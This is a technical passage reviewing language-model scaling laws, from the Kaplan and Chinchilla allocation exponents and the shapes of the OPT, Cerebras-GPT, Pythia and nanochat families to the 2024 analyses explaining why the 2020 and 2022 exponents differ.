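DeepMind put the compute for Gopher at 5.76 × 10²³ operations, or 6,667 PF-days. The 2020 trend, 1.3 billion × C_min^0.73, gives

1.3 billion × 6,667^0.73 ≈ 804 billion parameters

This calculation counts all the compute as C_min, as if the batches were very small. A run at the critical batch size uses twice C_min, so only 3,333 PF-days go into the formula, which then gives 485 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have read the law the second way, because they quote it as recommending 4.68 billion parameters for 10²¹ operations, which is what the formula gives after halving the compute.

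| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 trend, very small batches | 804 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 |
| 2020 trend, critical batch size | 485 billion | 200 billion | 0.4 |
| Gopher as built | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Approach 1 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Approach 2 | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| Approach 3, published | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 60 |
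| Approach 3, refit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Gopher was about four times too large by the 2022 results, but smaller than the optimal size under the 2020 law. If DeepMind had followed Kaplan et al. exactly, it would have built a model 7 to 12 times as large as the optimal size estimated by Approach 1.

Most of this gap comes from extrapolation. At 1 PF-day, near the top of the range that Kaplan et al. measured, their trend gives 1.3 billion parameters and Approach 1 gives about 0.85 billion. This difference is modest, and part of it comes from how the two groups count parameters. But because the exponents are 0.73 and 0.50, the ratio between the two predictions grows as C^0.23, which adds another factor of 7.6 at Gopher's compute. At 10²⁸ operations, the lower end of the range in *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, the 2020 trend gives 600 to 1,000 trillion parameters and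 Approach 1 gives about 9 trillion.

The 2022 laws also required extrapolation, but less. The largest compute budget in Approach 2 was about 1/200 of Gopher's. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the optimal model sizes fell slightly below a straight line at the highest budgets, and warned that their own estimates of optimal size might be too large.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

To test the prediction, the team trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, with about as much compute as was used for Gopher. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, the upper end of the 40 to 70 billion range from the three approaches.

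| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (average over 62 tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

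Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It also had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. Hoffmann and colleagues caution, however, that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher and so is more likely to have seen some of the test material. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, so it needs much less compute to run.

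The result was decisive for practical purposes, but it is a less clean measurement of the best division of compute because the team also changed other things. Chinchilla used AdamW, an improved version of Gopher's optimizer, and kept a more precise copy of its weights during training. In a side test on a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes alone clearly lowered the loss. The tokenizer and the mixture of training text also differed slightly.

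The loss formula suggests that such details could matter, because it predicts only a small gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. With the refitted constants, it predicts 2.00 nats for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap of about 0.03. The published constants give a gap of about 0.05. Near the optimum, loss changes slowly with model size, so even a fourfold error in size raises the loss by only 1 to 2 percent. Some of Chinchilla's advantage probably came from its better optimizer.

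A smaller experiment avoided most of these problems. At 10²¹ operations, the team trained one model with 4.74 billion parameters, near the size they attributed to Kaplan et al., and one with 2.80 billion, near their own estimate. Both used the same batch size, learning rate and aspect ratio. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. However, the fitted formulas predict a difference of only 0.01 to 0.02 nats, so the result is consistent with the 2022 exponent but constrains it only weakly. The best evidence for equal growth remains the trend across the 400 runs.

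### The shape of the models in the 2022 study

Hoffmann and colleagues did not investigate width and depth. They list the width-to-depth ratio among the settings for which they relied on existing work and rules of thumb. They cite Levine et al. on the best depth and say they used slightly shallower models because these ran faster on their hardware.

The table below compares the depths of some of their models, and of Gopher, with the depth that Levine's fitted line gives for the same number of non-embedding parameters.

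| Parameters | Layers × width | Aspect ratio | Layers by Levine's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 million | 10 × 640 | 64 | 20 |
| 305 million | 20 × 1,024 | 51 | 30 |
| 1.1 billion | 26 × 1,792 | 69 | 40 |
| 6.8 billion | 40 × 3,584 | 90 | 54 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 80 × 8,192 | 102 | 72 |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 80 × 16,384 | 205 | 84 |

The smaller models have only half to three quarters of the projected layers, while Chinchilla has slightly more than projected. In these examples from the scaling runs, the width-to-depth ratio rises from between 50 and 65 in the smallest models to 90 at 6.8 billion parameters. The 2022 exponents therefore describe growth along one path, on which models become somewhat wider relative to their depth as they grow. The study did not compare this path with another.

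Chinchilla and Gopher also differ in shape. Both have 80 layers, but Chinchilla is half as wide, so it has a quarter of the parameters and half the width-to-depth ratio. In the tests of Kaplan et al., a 21-fold change in this ratio raised the loss by at most 3 percent, so a twofold change probably changes the loss by less than 1 percent. But the better division of compute is predicted to lower the loss by only 1 to 2 percent, so an effect of shape would not be negligible by comparison.

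Many researchers have since fixed both the width-to-depth ratio and the number of training tokens per parameter. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) compared optimizers by training transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, increasing width and depth in proportion. All the models they list with 254 million parameters or more have a width-to-depth ratio of 85.

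## 2022–2026: open model families built at a near-constant shape

GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla were not available for download, so outside researchers could not study how such models change with size. From 2022, several groups released the weights or code for whole families of models. OPT, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia took most of their widths and depths from GPT-3, and nanochat computes its width from its depth by a fixed rule. Their shapes are similar mostly because of copying, so the similarity is weak evidence that anyone has found the best ratio. Parameter counts below include embeddings unless noted otherwise.

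### OPT: GPT-3's shapes, released for research

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) presented a family of language models from Meta AI that roughly matched GPT-3 in size and performance. Only a few well-funded laboratories then had full access to such large models, and the team wanted other researchers to study the models' bias, toxicity and robustness. Meta released the models up to 66 billion parameters, the code and a logbook of the largest model's training, and offered researchers the largest model on request.

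Meta's OPT team largely copied GPT-3's architecture and settings, for transparency and to lower the risk of unstable training. They left out GPT-3's 760-million-parameter size and added sizes of 30 and 66 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Layers × width | Aspect ratio | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 × 768 | 64 | 300 billion | 2,400 |
| 350 million | 24 × 1,024 | 43 | 300 billion | 860 |
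| 1.3 billion | 24 × 2,048 | 85 | 300 billion | 230 |
| 2.7 billion | 32 × 2,560 | 80 | 300 billion | 110 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 × 4,096 | 128 | 300 billion | 45 |
| 13 billion | 40 × 5,120 | 128 | 300 billion | 23 |
| 30 billion | 48 × 7,168 | 149 | 300 billion | 10 |
| 66 billion | 64 × 9,216 | 144 | 300 billion | 4.5 |
| 175 billion | 96 × 12,288 | 128 | 300 billion | 1.7 |

The aspect ratio varies 3.5-fold and tends to rise with model size. Only the models with at least 6.7 billion parameters have nearly the same shape, with ratios from 128 to 149.

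OPT appeared in May 2022, just over a month after the Chinchilla study, but kept GPT-3's token budget. Its training data contained only about 180 billion tokens, so a full training run went through it about 1.7 times.

The largest run was unstable even though the team had copied GPT-3. When its loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. The 175-billion-parameter model therefore had a different learning-rate schedule from the smaller ones, which makes its loss less useful for fitting loss against model size.

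### Cerebras-GPT: 20 tokens per parameter

In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) set out to build an open family that used its training compute as efficiently as possible. They worked at Cerebras Systems, which makes computers with wafer-sized chips, and also wanted to show how easily these computers could train models of increasing size. They trained all seven models on the Pile and chose their shapes by either aiming for an aspect ratio of about 80 or copying GPT-3.

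| Parameters | Layers × width | Aspect ratio | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 10 × 768 | 77 | 2.2 billion | 20 |
| 256 million | 14 × 1,088 | 78 | 5.1 billion | 20 |
| 590 million | 18 × 1,536 | 85 | 11.8 billion | 20 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 × 2,048 | 85 | 26.3 billion | 20 |
| 2.7 billion | 32 × 2,560 | 80 | 53.0 billion | 20 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 × 4,096 | 128 | 133.2 billion | 20 |
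| 13 billion | 40 × 5,120 | 128 | 257.1 billion | 20 |

The aspect ratio is nearly constant up to 2.7 billion parameters, then jumps to 128 for the two largest models. From the smallest model to the largest, parameters and tokens both grow about 117-fold, so compute, not counting attention, grows nearly 14,000-fold.

Dey and colleagues fitted the loss on the Pile's test text as a function of training compute C, in operations:

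L = 0.5066 + (C / 5.984 × 10²²)^−0.0737

An earlier fit, using only the models up to 6.7 billion parameters, predicted the loss of the 13-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 percent. This is good evidence that, in a family built with one recipe, the losses of the smaller models can be used to predict the loss of the next larger one, at least when compute increases by about four times.

The Cerebras fit includes a floor of 0.51 nats, so its exponent is not directly comparable with the 0.050 of Kaplan et al. The log-log slope of its total loss falls from about 0.059 at the smallest model to 0.050 at the largest. The constants of Hoffmann et al., which include a higher floor of 1.69 nats, imply a compute exponent of about 0.15. Seven models are too few to determine the Cerebras fit's three constants well, so its floor is not a reliable estimate of the entropy of the Pile.

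Dey's team tested the figure of 20 tokens per parameter by training models of 111, 256 and 590 million parameters at several token-to-parameter ratios. Losses were lowest between 20 and 30 tokens per parameter and hardly changed between 20 and 40. Most of the differences were no larger than the variation between random seeds, about 0.35 percent.

They also read points off a plot in the Chinchilla paper and fitted a curve for the cost of choosing a different ratio. If τ is the number of tokens per parameter, the excess loss, as a fraction, is

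0.023 × [½ ln(20 / τ)]²

At 40 tokens per parameter this gives 0.3 percent, and at 300 it gives 4.2 percent. The curve's minimum is at 20 by construction, so it isn't independent evidence for that figure. The small runs show that 20 is close to the best value on the Pile, but they don't rule out 30.

### Pythia: the same text for every size

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced models for studying how behavior develops during training and changes with size. The research group EleutherAI led the project. The team trained models of eight sizes on the Pile and the same eight sizes on a version with near-duplicate documents removed, and saved 154 checkpoints from each run. All the models in each set trained on the same text in the same order.

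Pythia's architecture and settings largely follow GPT-3. Five of its eight sizes have the same layers as an OPT model. The parameter counts in their names differ because Pythia has separate embedding tables for input and output. For example, Pythia's 410-million-parameter model corresponds to OPT's 350-million-parameter one.

| Parameters | Non-embedding parameters | Layers × width | Aspect ratio | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
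|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 19 million | 6 × 512 | 85 | 300 billion | 4,300 |
| 160 million | 85 million | 12 × 768 | 64 | 300 billion | 1,900 |
| 410 million | 302 million | 24 × 1,024 | 43 | 300 billion | 730 |
| 1.0 billion | 806 million | 16 × 2,048 | 128 | 300 billion | 300 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.21 billion | 24 × 2,048 | 85 | 300 billion | 210 |
| 2.8 billion | 2.52 billion | 32 × 2,560 | 80 | 300 billion | 110 |
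| 6.9 billion | 6.44 billion | 32 × 4,096 | 128 | 300 billion | 43 |
| 12 billion | 11.3 billion | 36 × 5,120 | 142 | 300 billion | 25 |

Pythia's aspect ratio varies across model sizes. It halves over the first three sizes, triples at the fourth, and is highest at the largest.

Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. They used batches of about 2 million tokens at every size, four to eight times the usual batch for models below a billion parameters, and reported no convergence problems. They also computed attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, although earlier groups had reported that this hurt models below 6 billion parameters. The models still performed about as well as OPT models of the same size.

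Pythia and Cerebras-GPT share a dataset and several model shapes, but they differ in how the number of training tokens varies with model size. Dey and colleagues evaluated both families on the Pile's test set and corrected for their different vocabularies.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Training operations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million | 730 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.971 |
| Cerebras-GPT, 2.7 billion | 20 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.834 |
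| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 110 | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 1.720 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 25 | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.582 |
| Cerebras-GPT, 13 billion | 20 | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.572 |

The Cerebras model in the second row has a 7 percent lower loss than the Pythia model in the first row, for the same training compute. The Pythia model in the third row has nearly the same number of parameters as that Cerebras model and a 6 percent lower loss, but it took more than five times as much compute to train. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, the two families train on similar amounts of data, because Pythia's 300 billion tokens are only slightly more than the 20 per parameter used for the Cerebras models.

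The Cerebras design minimizes training compute, but a larger model also needs more compute each time someone uses it. Dey and colleagues estimate that most of their models reach a lower loss for the total compute of training and use until they have processed roughly 200 billion tokens in use. Beyond that, smaller models trained for longer are better.

### nanochat: one setting for the whole model

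The clearest current example of the convention is *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a small training program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. He describes it as a simple experimental setup for training language models on a single machine with eight GPUs for less than $1,000. By spring 2026, users could train a model at the level of GPT-2 in about two hours for $48.

The user chooses the depth, and the program calculates everything else. According to the documentation page *scaling laws*, the width is 64 times the depth, rounded to a multiple of 128. At even depths no rounding is needed, so the aspect ratio is exactly 64. The weights in the layers then number

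12 × depth × (64 × depth)² = 49,152 × depth³

Doubling the depth also doubles the width and multiplies the number of these weights by eight. The program sets the number of training tokens in proportion to a count of the model's weights, so the depth also determines the token budget.

On January 7, 2026, Karpathy published a first series of models with depths from 10 to 20, which took about four hours and $100 to train. According to Blockchain.News' *Karpathy Reveals nanochat Scaling-Law Breakthrough* (2026), he compared model sizes at fixed compute and found that the best numbers of parameters and tokens both grew with compute, with an exponent near 0.5. The best ratio was about 8 tokens per parameter at every budget, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

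The exponents agree with those of Hoffmann et al., but they come from a narrow range of compute. The published script uses four budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations, while Approach 2 of Hoffmann et al. covered a 500-fold range. Over a tenfold range, a 10 percent error in the best model size at one end shifts the exponent by 0.04. The model sizes are also far apart, since a 14-layer model has 59 percent more weights in its layers than a 12-layer one.

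#### Which parameters to count

The later default is 10.5 tokens per parameter. For this ratio, the program counts the weights in the layers and the output matrix, but not the input embeddings or the "value embeddings", which are extra tables in every other layer that add a vector for each token to the attention values. Looking up a vector takes almost no computation, so these tables add many parameters but hardly any compute.

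The table below shows the default at five depths, with nanochat's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. The last three columns describe the same training runs using different ways of counting parameters.

| Layers × width | Aspect ratio | Tokens | Tokens per parameter, default count | Layers only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 768 | 64 | 1.2 billion | 10.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| 16 × 1,024 | 64 | 2.5 billion | 10.5 | 12.3 | 4.6 |
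| 20 × 1,280 | 64 | 4.6 billion | 10.5 | 11.6 | 5.1 |
| 24 × 1,536 | 64 | 7.7 billion | 10.5 | 11.3 | 5.5 |
| 26 × 1,664 | 64 | 9.6 billion | 10.5 | 11.2 | 5.7 |

The 24-layer model has 1.38 billion parameters in total, fewer than half of them in its layers. The same total is also given for *nanochat-d24* (2026), a model trained with a port of Karpathy's code.

The choice of which parameters to count affects the ratio's trend as well as its level. As the models grow, the ratio stays constant under the default count, falls if N includes only the layers' parameters, and rises if N includes all parameters. A family can therefore follow the rule of equal growth under one definition of N but not under another.

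A change in how parameters were counted could also explain part of the increase from 8 to 10.5. If the January count included both the input and output tables, and the models had the same vocabulary but no value embeddings, then 8 tokens per parameter would become 10.4 at depth 10 and 8.8 at depth 20 under the later count.

It is less clear why both figures are so far below 20. Wang (2026), in *Nanochat*, suggests that the best ratio shrinks at small budgets, and estimates that Hoffmann's formula would give about 8 at nanochat's scale. But at 10¹⁹ operations, the formula's published constants before rounding give about 23 tokens per parameter, and the corrected fit by Besiroglu et al. gives about 24. Wang also points to nanochat's unusual architecture, its tokenizer and its training text. These are more plausible causes, but no one has tested them separately.

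Training at 8 tokens per parameter instead of 20 would raise the loss by only about 0.5 percent, if the Chinchilla-based curve from Dey's team also holds below 20.

nanochat's users do not always follow the default either. Wang reports that the script for reaching GPT-2's level as fast as possible trains a 24-layer model at a ratio of 8, because a larger model with less training reaches the target sooner. An earlier 32-layer model had 1.88 billion parameters and 37.6 billion training tokens, or 20 per parameter. Its width of 2,048 keeps the aspect ratio at 64, so the shape stayed fixed while the token ratio changed.

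### Why developers keep one shape

A near-constant shape lets developers reuse settings. The best learning rate, batch size and initial weights can all depend on width and depth. If a single number determines both, a developer can tune a small model and use a simple rule to choose settings for larger ones. A developer can also copy settings from an earlier model with the same width and depth. OPT, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia all include a model with 24 layers of width 2,048 and one with 32 layers of width 4,096, and all three teams used peak learning rates of 0.0002 for the first and 0.00012 for the second.

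With copied settings, the losses of the main Cerebras-GPT models scattered around their own scaling law with a standard deviation of 0.66 percent, and training sometimes became unstable. Dey and colleagues therefore trained a second set of models, up to 2.7 billion parameters, with maximal update parametrization (μP). This method adjusts initial weights and learning rates according to width, so that settings tuned on a narrow model also suit a wide one.

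Cerebras-GPT tuned a model of 40 million parameters and used its base learning rate for all five larger sizes. The losses were 0.43 percent lower on average than the first scaling law predicted, and the scatter fell to 0.04 percent. Since random seeds alone change the loss by about 0.35 percent, some of that consistency must be luck. The theory behind μP covers only changes in width, but these models also grew from 10 to 32 layers.

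nanochat has similar rules, tuned at depth 12. The batch size grows as the 0.383 power of the number of training tokens, the learning rate grows as the square root of the batch size, and weight decay falls as training gets longer. If users could set width and depth independently, Karpathy would have to check that these rules worked for every combination. Even along one line they are only approximate. Wang quotes an entry in the project's log from January 2026 that says the fine-tuning that won at depth 12 "actively hurts at d20".

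Hardware is another reason to keep the shape nearly constant. GPUs multiply matrices most efficiently when the dimensions are multiples of certain block sizes, and a developer who has worked out how to split one model among many chips can often adapt the plan to the next size. nanochat rounds its width to a multiple of 128, which keeps every attention head the same size. On Cerebras machines, the share of the chips' computing power in use at all seven model sizes stayed within 8 percent of its value for the smallest model. This shows that models with a nearly constant shape can run efficiently over a wide range of sizes, but Dey and colleagues did not compare that shape with others.

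A shared shape also makes models easier to compare. Five Pythia models match OPT models in width and depth, so researchers can use them to compare the effects of different data and training methods. Karpathy gives a related reason in a passage reproduced in *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)* (Kostov, 2026). He writes that a developer should optimize a whole family of models controlled by the compute budget, because the family's steady improvement gives confidence that "the big run" will be worth the money. For the same reason, he accepts a change to nanochat only if it works at every depth.

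### What these families can and cannot measure

A family like Pythia is well suited to studying the effects of model size and training time. Biderman and colleagues found, for example, that models with at least 2.8 billion parameters became more accurate on questions about terms common in the training text, but only after about 45 percent of training. Smaller models largely lacked this pattern. Differences in data could not explain the result, because all the models were trained on the same text in the same order.

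The checkpoints are less useful for fitting a law for training tokens, because most were saved before the learning rate had fully decayed. Cerebras-GPT avoids this problem by giving each model its own learning-rate schedule, but its main runs always increase parameters and tokens together. These runs can be used to predict the loss at a larger compute budget, but not to separate the effect of more parameters from that of more tokens.

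Pythia's aspect ratio varies between sizes, which allows a small check on the effect of shape. The 1.0-billion-parameter model has a ratio of 128, while the next smaller and next larger models have ratios of 43 and 85. A straight line between the losses of these two neighbors, with loss and non-embedding parameters both on logarithmic scales, gives a predicted loss of 1.843 for the 1.0-billion-parameter model, and its measured loss is 1.845. This fits the finding of Kaplan et al. that shape has little effect, but it is a single run, and no two Pythia sizes have the same number of parameters for a direct comparison.

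No family with a fixed aspect ratio can separate the effects of width and depth. Suppose the part of the loss due to model size falls as

1 / (width^p × depth^q)

In nanochat, depth is always width / 64, so this part falls as width^−(p+q). The number of weights in the layers grows as the cube of width, so the exponent for the number of weights is (p + q) / 3. Setting both p and q to 0.5 would fit nanochat just as well as setting p to 0.8 and q to 0.2, since both give an exponent of 0.33. But if a developer increased only the width, the number of weights would grow as the square of width, and the exponent would be p / 2, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

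## 2024: why the 2020 and 2022 exponents differ

Chinchilla's results persuaded developers to train on more text, but it remained unclear why Kaplan and colleagues had found an allocation exponent of 0.73 and Hoffmann and colleagues 0.50 when both had trained similar transformers. In June 2024, Porian and colleagues and Pearce and Song independently published explanations. Both attribute the gap mainly to choices that distort the results for small models, and neither supports Hoffmann and colleagues' earlier explanation.

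### The explanation from 2022

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the difference between the exponents to the 2020 study's use of a single learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues measured losses for shorter training partway through long runs, before the learning rate had decayed, so the losses were higher than they would have been in runs planned to be short. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made training on less data look less effective than it is, and contributed to the 2020 conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

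Their tests showed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent. If the missing decay raised the loss of every model by the same amount at a given budget, the same model size would still be best. The exponent changes only if the missing decay shifts the best size by a factor that depends on the budget.

A schedule also has two parts, warmup and decay. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the warmup fixed in their test and varied only the length of the decay. Porian and colleagues, like other researchers before them, took the explanation to be about decay.

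### One experiment in five versions

Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected one choice at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs. They used two datasets: OpenWebText2, with about 30 billion tokens that resemble Kaplan's training text, and RefinedWeb, with about 600 billion tokens of general web text, which is closer to what DeepMind used. At each of 12 compute budgets, from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, they plotted loss against model size and found the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law relating these sizes to compute.

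Each row of the table includes the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row replaces the matched decay with a constant learning rate after warmup.

| Version | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Range of best tokens per parameter, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.864 | 0.835 | 5 to 2,617 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 8 to 262 |
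| Warmup shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 55 |
| Decay matched to run length | 0.574 | 0.571 | 7 to 42 |
| Optimizer tuned, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 11 to 22 |

The reproduction should be compared with 0.88, the 2020 exponent before the correction for batch size. The data used for the 2020 fits are not public, so *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) substitutes 238 measurements from Porian's long-warmup runs.

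#### The last layer

The output matrix, which turns the final vector into probabilities, uses as much compute per weight as any other matrix. Kaplan and colleagues listed this compute in their table of operations but left it out of the total. Porian and colleagues suggest that this was because the same weights also served as the input embeddings, which the model only looks up.

The output matrix holds 94 percent of the weights used in multiplications in Porian's smallest model, which has 3 layers of width 96, but only 8 percent in the largest, which has 30 layers of width 1,504. Leaving it out understates the compute needed to train the smallest model by a factor of about 16, and the largest by a factor of only 1.09. This makes small models look better than they are at low compute budgets, so the best model size seems to start low and rise steeply as compute increases. Counting the matrix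 lowered the exponent by 0.165 on OpenWebText2 and 0.129 on RefinedWeb.

#### Warmup

The fixed warmup of 1.57 billion tokens was too long for small models. At 20 tokens per parameter, Porian's smallest model would train on only about 100 million tokens, so its learning rate would end at 7 percent of the intended peak. At low budgets, it was better to choose a smaller model and train it on more tokens to get through the warmup. Once a budget was large enough for that, the best number of tokens grew slowly and most additional compute went into model size, which produced a high exponent.

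Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters, N. The best training length was then always at least five times the warmup, and the exponent fell by another 0.10 on both datasets. They also trained a model with 108 million parameters on about 2.1 billion tokens, using different warmup lengths. Its loss stayed between 3.53 and 3.55 nats for warmups from N/4 to 8N but rose to 3.59 at 16N, which is about 1.7 billion tokens and close to the 2020 setting.

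#### Decay

The 2020 schedule lowers the learning rate over 131 billion tokens. At each of Porian's compute budgets, the best run used at most 10 billion tokens. The rate had fallen by less than 1.5 percent at that point, so both large and small models trained with almost no decay.

To test whether learning rate decay mattered, Porian and colleagues did a separate run for each combination of model size and compute budget, with a cosine schedule that fell to 1 percent of the peak rate by the end. This roughly doubled the compute needed for the experiment, because they could no longer read the losses for several budgets from one run. The exponent fell by only 0.03, and on OpenWebText2 the confidence intervals with and without decay overlap.

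After tuning the optimizer, Porian and colleagues got an exponent of about one half without learning-rate decay. Matching the decay is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to produce the 2022 exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues were right that decay lowers the loss, and in Porian's runs the benefit grew with compute. But decay hardly changed which model size was best. Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation is partly right only if "schedule" includes the warmup.

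#### Batch size, learning rate and β₂

With a batch of half a million tokens, Porian's smallest model takes only about 200 steps to process 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had corrected for this problem by calculation, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate in 642 short runs on models of up to 221 million parameters, and fitted rules to the results.

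For the smallest model, they chose a batch of about 41,000 tokens and a learning rate of 0.013. At that batch size, the model trains for about 2,500 steps. For the largest, they chose 1.3 million tokens and 0.0024. They also had to change β₂, a setting of the AdamW optimizer. AdamW scales each weight's updates by a running average of its squared gradients, and β₂ controls how far back the average reaches. Small batches give noisier gradients, so they need a longer average. With β₂ fixed at the usual 0.95, small batches performed badly and the best batch size no longer followed a consistent trend.

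The original fixed settings, a batch of 2¹⁹ tokens and a learning rate of 0.003, are close to what these rules give for the model with 221 million parameters. The settings become steadily worse as models get smaller, so using them for every model puts the smaller ones at a disadvantage.

### Why the slope changed

All three main causes matter most for small models. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the best loss by up to 0.5 nats at the lowest budgets, but made little difference at the highest. The output matrix is also a negligible part of large models. Errors that shrink with scale change the slope of a fitted line, which makes its predictions least accurate when someone extends it to much larger budgets.

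The effects on loss and compute partly cancelled. The long warmup and large batches made the loss too high, while leaving the last layer out of the compute count made the compute too low. As a result, the curves of best loss against compute for Porian's first and last versions nearly match. Porian and colleagues think this may be a coincidence, but it means a law can predict the loss from compute quite well even when the model size it gives is wrong.

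*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated how much extra compute a developer would need by following the 2020 law, assuming the 2022 law is correct. It found that training under either law is about equally efficient at the budgets Kaplan's team tested, and that the gap widens at larger budgets. Over much of the range of budgets now in use, switching to the 2022 law reduces the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that developers followed the 2020 law closely, but the developers of GPT-3 and its successors did not.

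### How firm the corrections are

In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) object that Porian and colleagues fitted each law to only 16 training runs and used losses interpolated between checkpoints. The small number of runs is a fair concern for the versions with a single schedule, where one run per model supplies the losses for many budgets. The concern applies less to the version with matched decay, which used six or seven separate runs at each of the 12 budgets and gave nearly the same exponent as the version before it. The exponents from the two datasets also agree to within 0.03 at every step.

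A more serious concern is that Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio. This could favor models trained at that ratio and push the exponent toward one half. They used the loss curves from the tuning runs to estimate how the exponent would change if they tuned separately at every ratio. The estimated change was less than 0.032 and took the exponent further from the 2020 value.

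The size of each correction depends on the order in which the corrections are made. Tuning the optimizer as the last step lowered the RefinedWeb exponent by 0.105, measured from the version with short warmup and no matched decay. Tuning it while keeping the long warmup and the old way of counting compute lowered the exponent by 0.118, from 0.835 to 0.717. These two figures are close, so the effect of tuning does not depend much on whether the other two errors are corrected.

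Differences in data might instead explain the gap. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of that dataset. Porian and colleagues found 0.518 on the same data, and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. When Porian and colleagues extrapolated their own tuned law to Chinchilla's compute, about 23,000 times their largest budget, it predicted a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's.

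### How the embedding share depends on shape

Pearce and Song focused on the parameter count and derived most of their result from published figures. They started with how embedding parameters' share of the total changes as a model grows.

For width d, depth L and a vocabulary of v tokens, the embedding table holds v × d weights and the layers hold 12 × L × d². Dividing one by the other gives

embeddings / layers = v / (12 × L × d)

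The following table applies this to a small network and to one with GPT-3's shape, both with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The counts include one token embedding matrix and omit the much smaller position embedding matrix.

| Layers × width | Aspect ratio | Parameters in layers | Parameters in embeddings | Embedding share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 512 | 64 | 25.2 million | 25.7 million | 51% |
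| 96 × 12,288 | 128 | 174 billion | 0.62 billion | 0.4% |

At a fixed aspect ratio r, the layers hold N = 12d³ / r weights, so the width and the embeddings both grow as the cube root of N. The total is

N_total = N + ω × N^(1/3), where ω = v × (r / 12)^(1/3)

At a fixed width-to-depth ratio, a model with 1,000 times as many weights in its layers is ten times as wide and has ten times as many embedding weights. Its ratio of embedding weights to layer weights is therefore a hundred times smaller.

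This rate of decline depends on the fixed aspect ratio. Embedding weights relative to layer weights would fall as N^(−1/2) instead of N^(−2/3) if only the width grew, and as 1/N if only the depth grew. A higher aspect ratio also means more embedding weights for the same N. So the error from leaving out embeddings depends partly on how a study scales width and depth.

Pearce and Song checked the formula against the list of models in the Chinchilla paper. When they let the power of N vary, the fit gave 0.34, very close to one third. Their value for ω, 47,491, implies an aspect ratio of 39, but the examples that Hoffmann and colleagues list have ratios of 51 to 90. Since ω depends only on the cube root of the ratio, this difference changes ω by at most about a third.

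### Turning 0.5 into 0.73

Pearce and Song then rewrote Hoffmann's formula for the loss in terms of N, the number of parameters in the layers, instead of total parameters. They also left the embeddings out of the compute, as Kaplan and colleagues had, and worked out the best N for each budget.

The result is not a power law. In a very small model nearly all the weights are embeddings, so the total grows only as N^(1/3). The part of the loss due to model size then falls as N^(−α/3) instead of N^(−α). Putting α/3 into the usual expression for the allocation exponent gives

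β / (α/3 + β)

With the constants from Epoch AI's corrected fit, this is 0.76. For very large models, the embeddings have a negligible effect, and the exponent approaches β / (α + β), or 0.51. The table shows values between these limits, calculated from Pearce and Song's formula for the local slope.

| Non-embedding parameters | Local allocation exponent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0.83 |
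| 1 million | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 |

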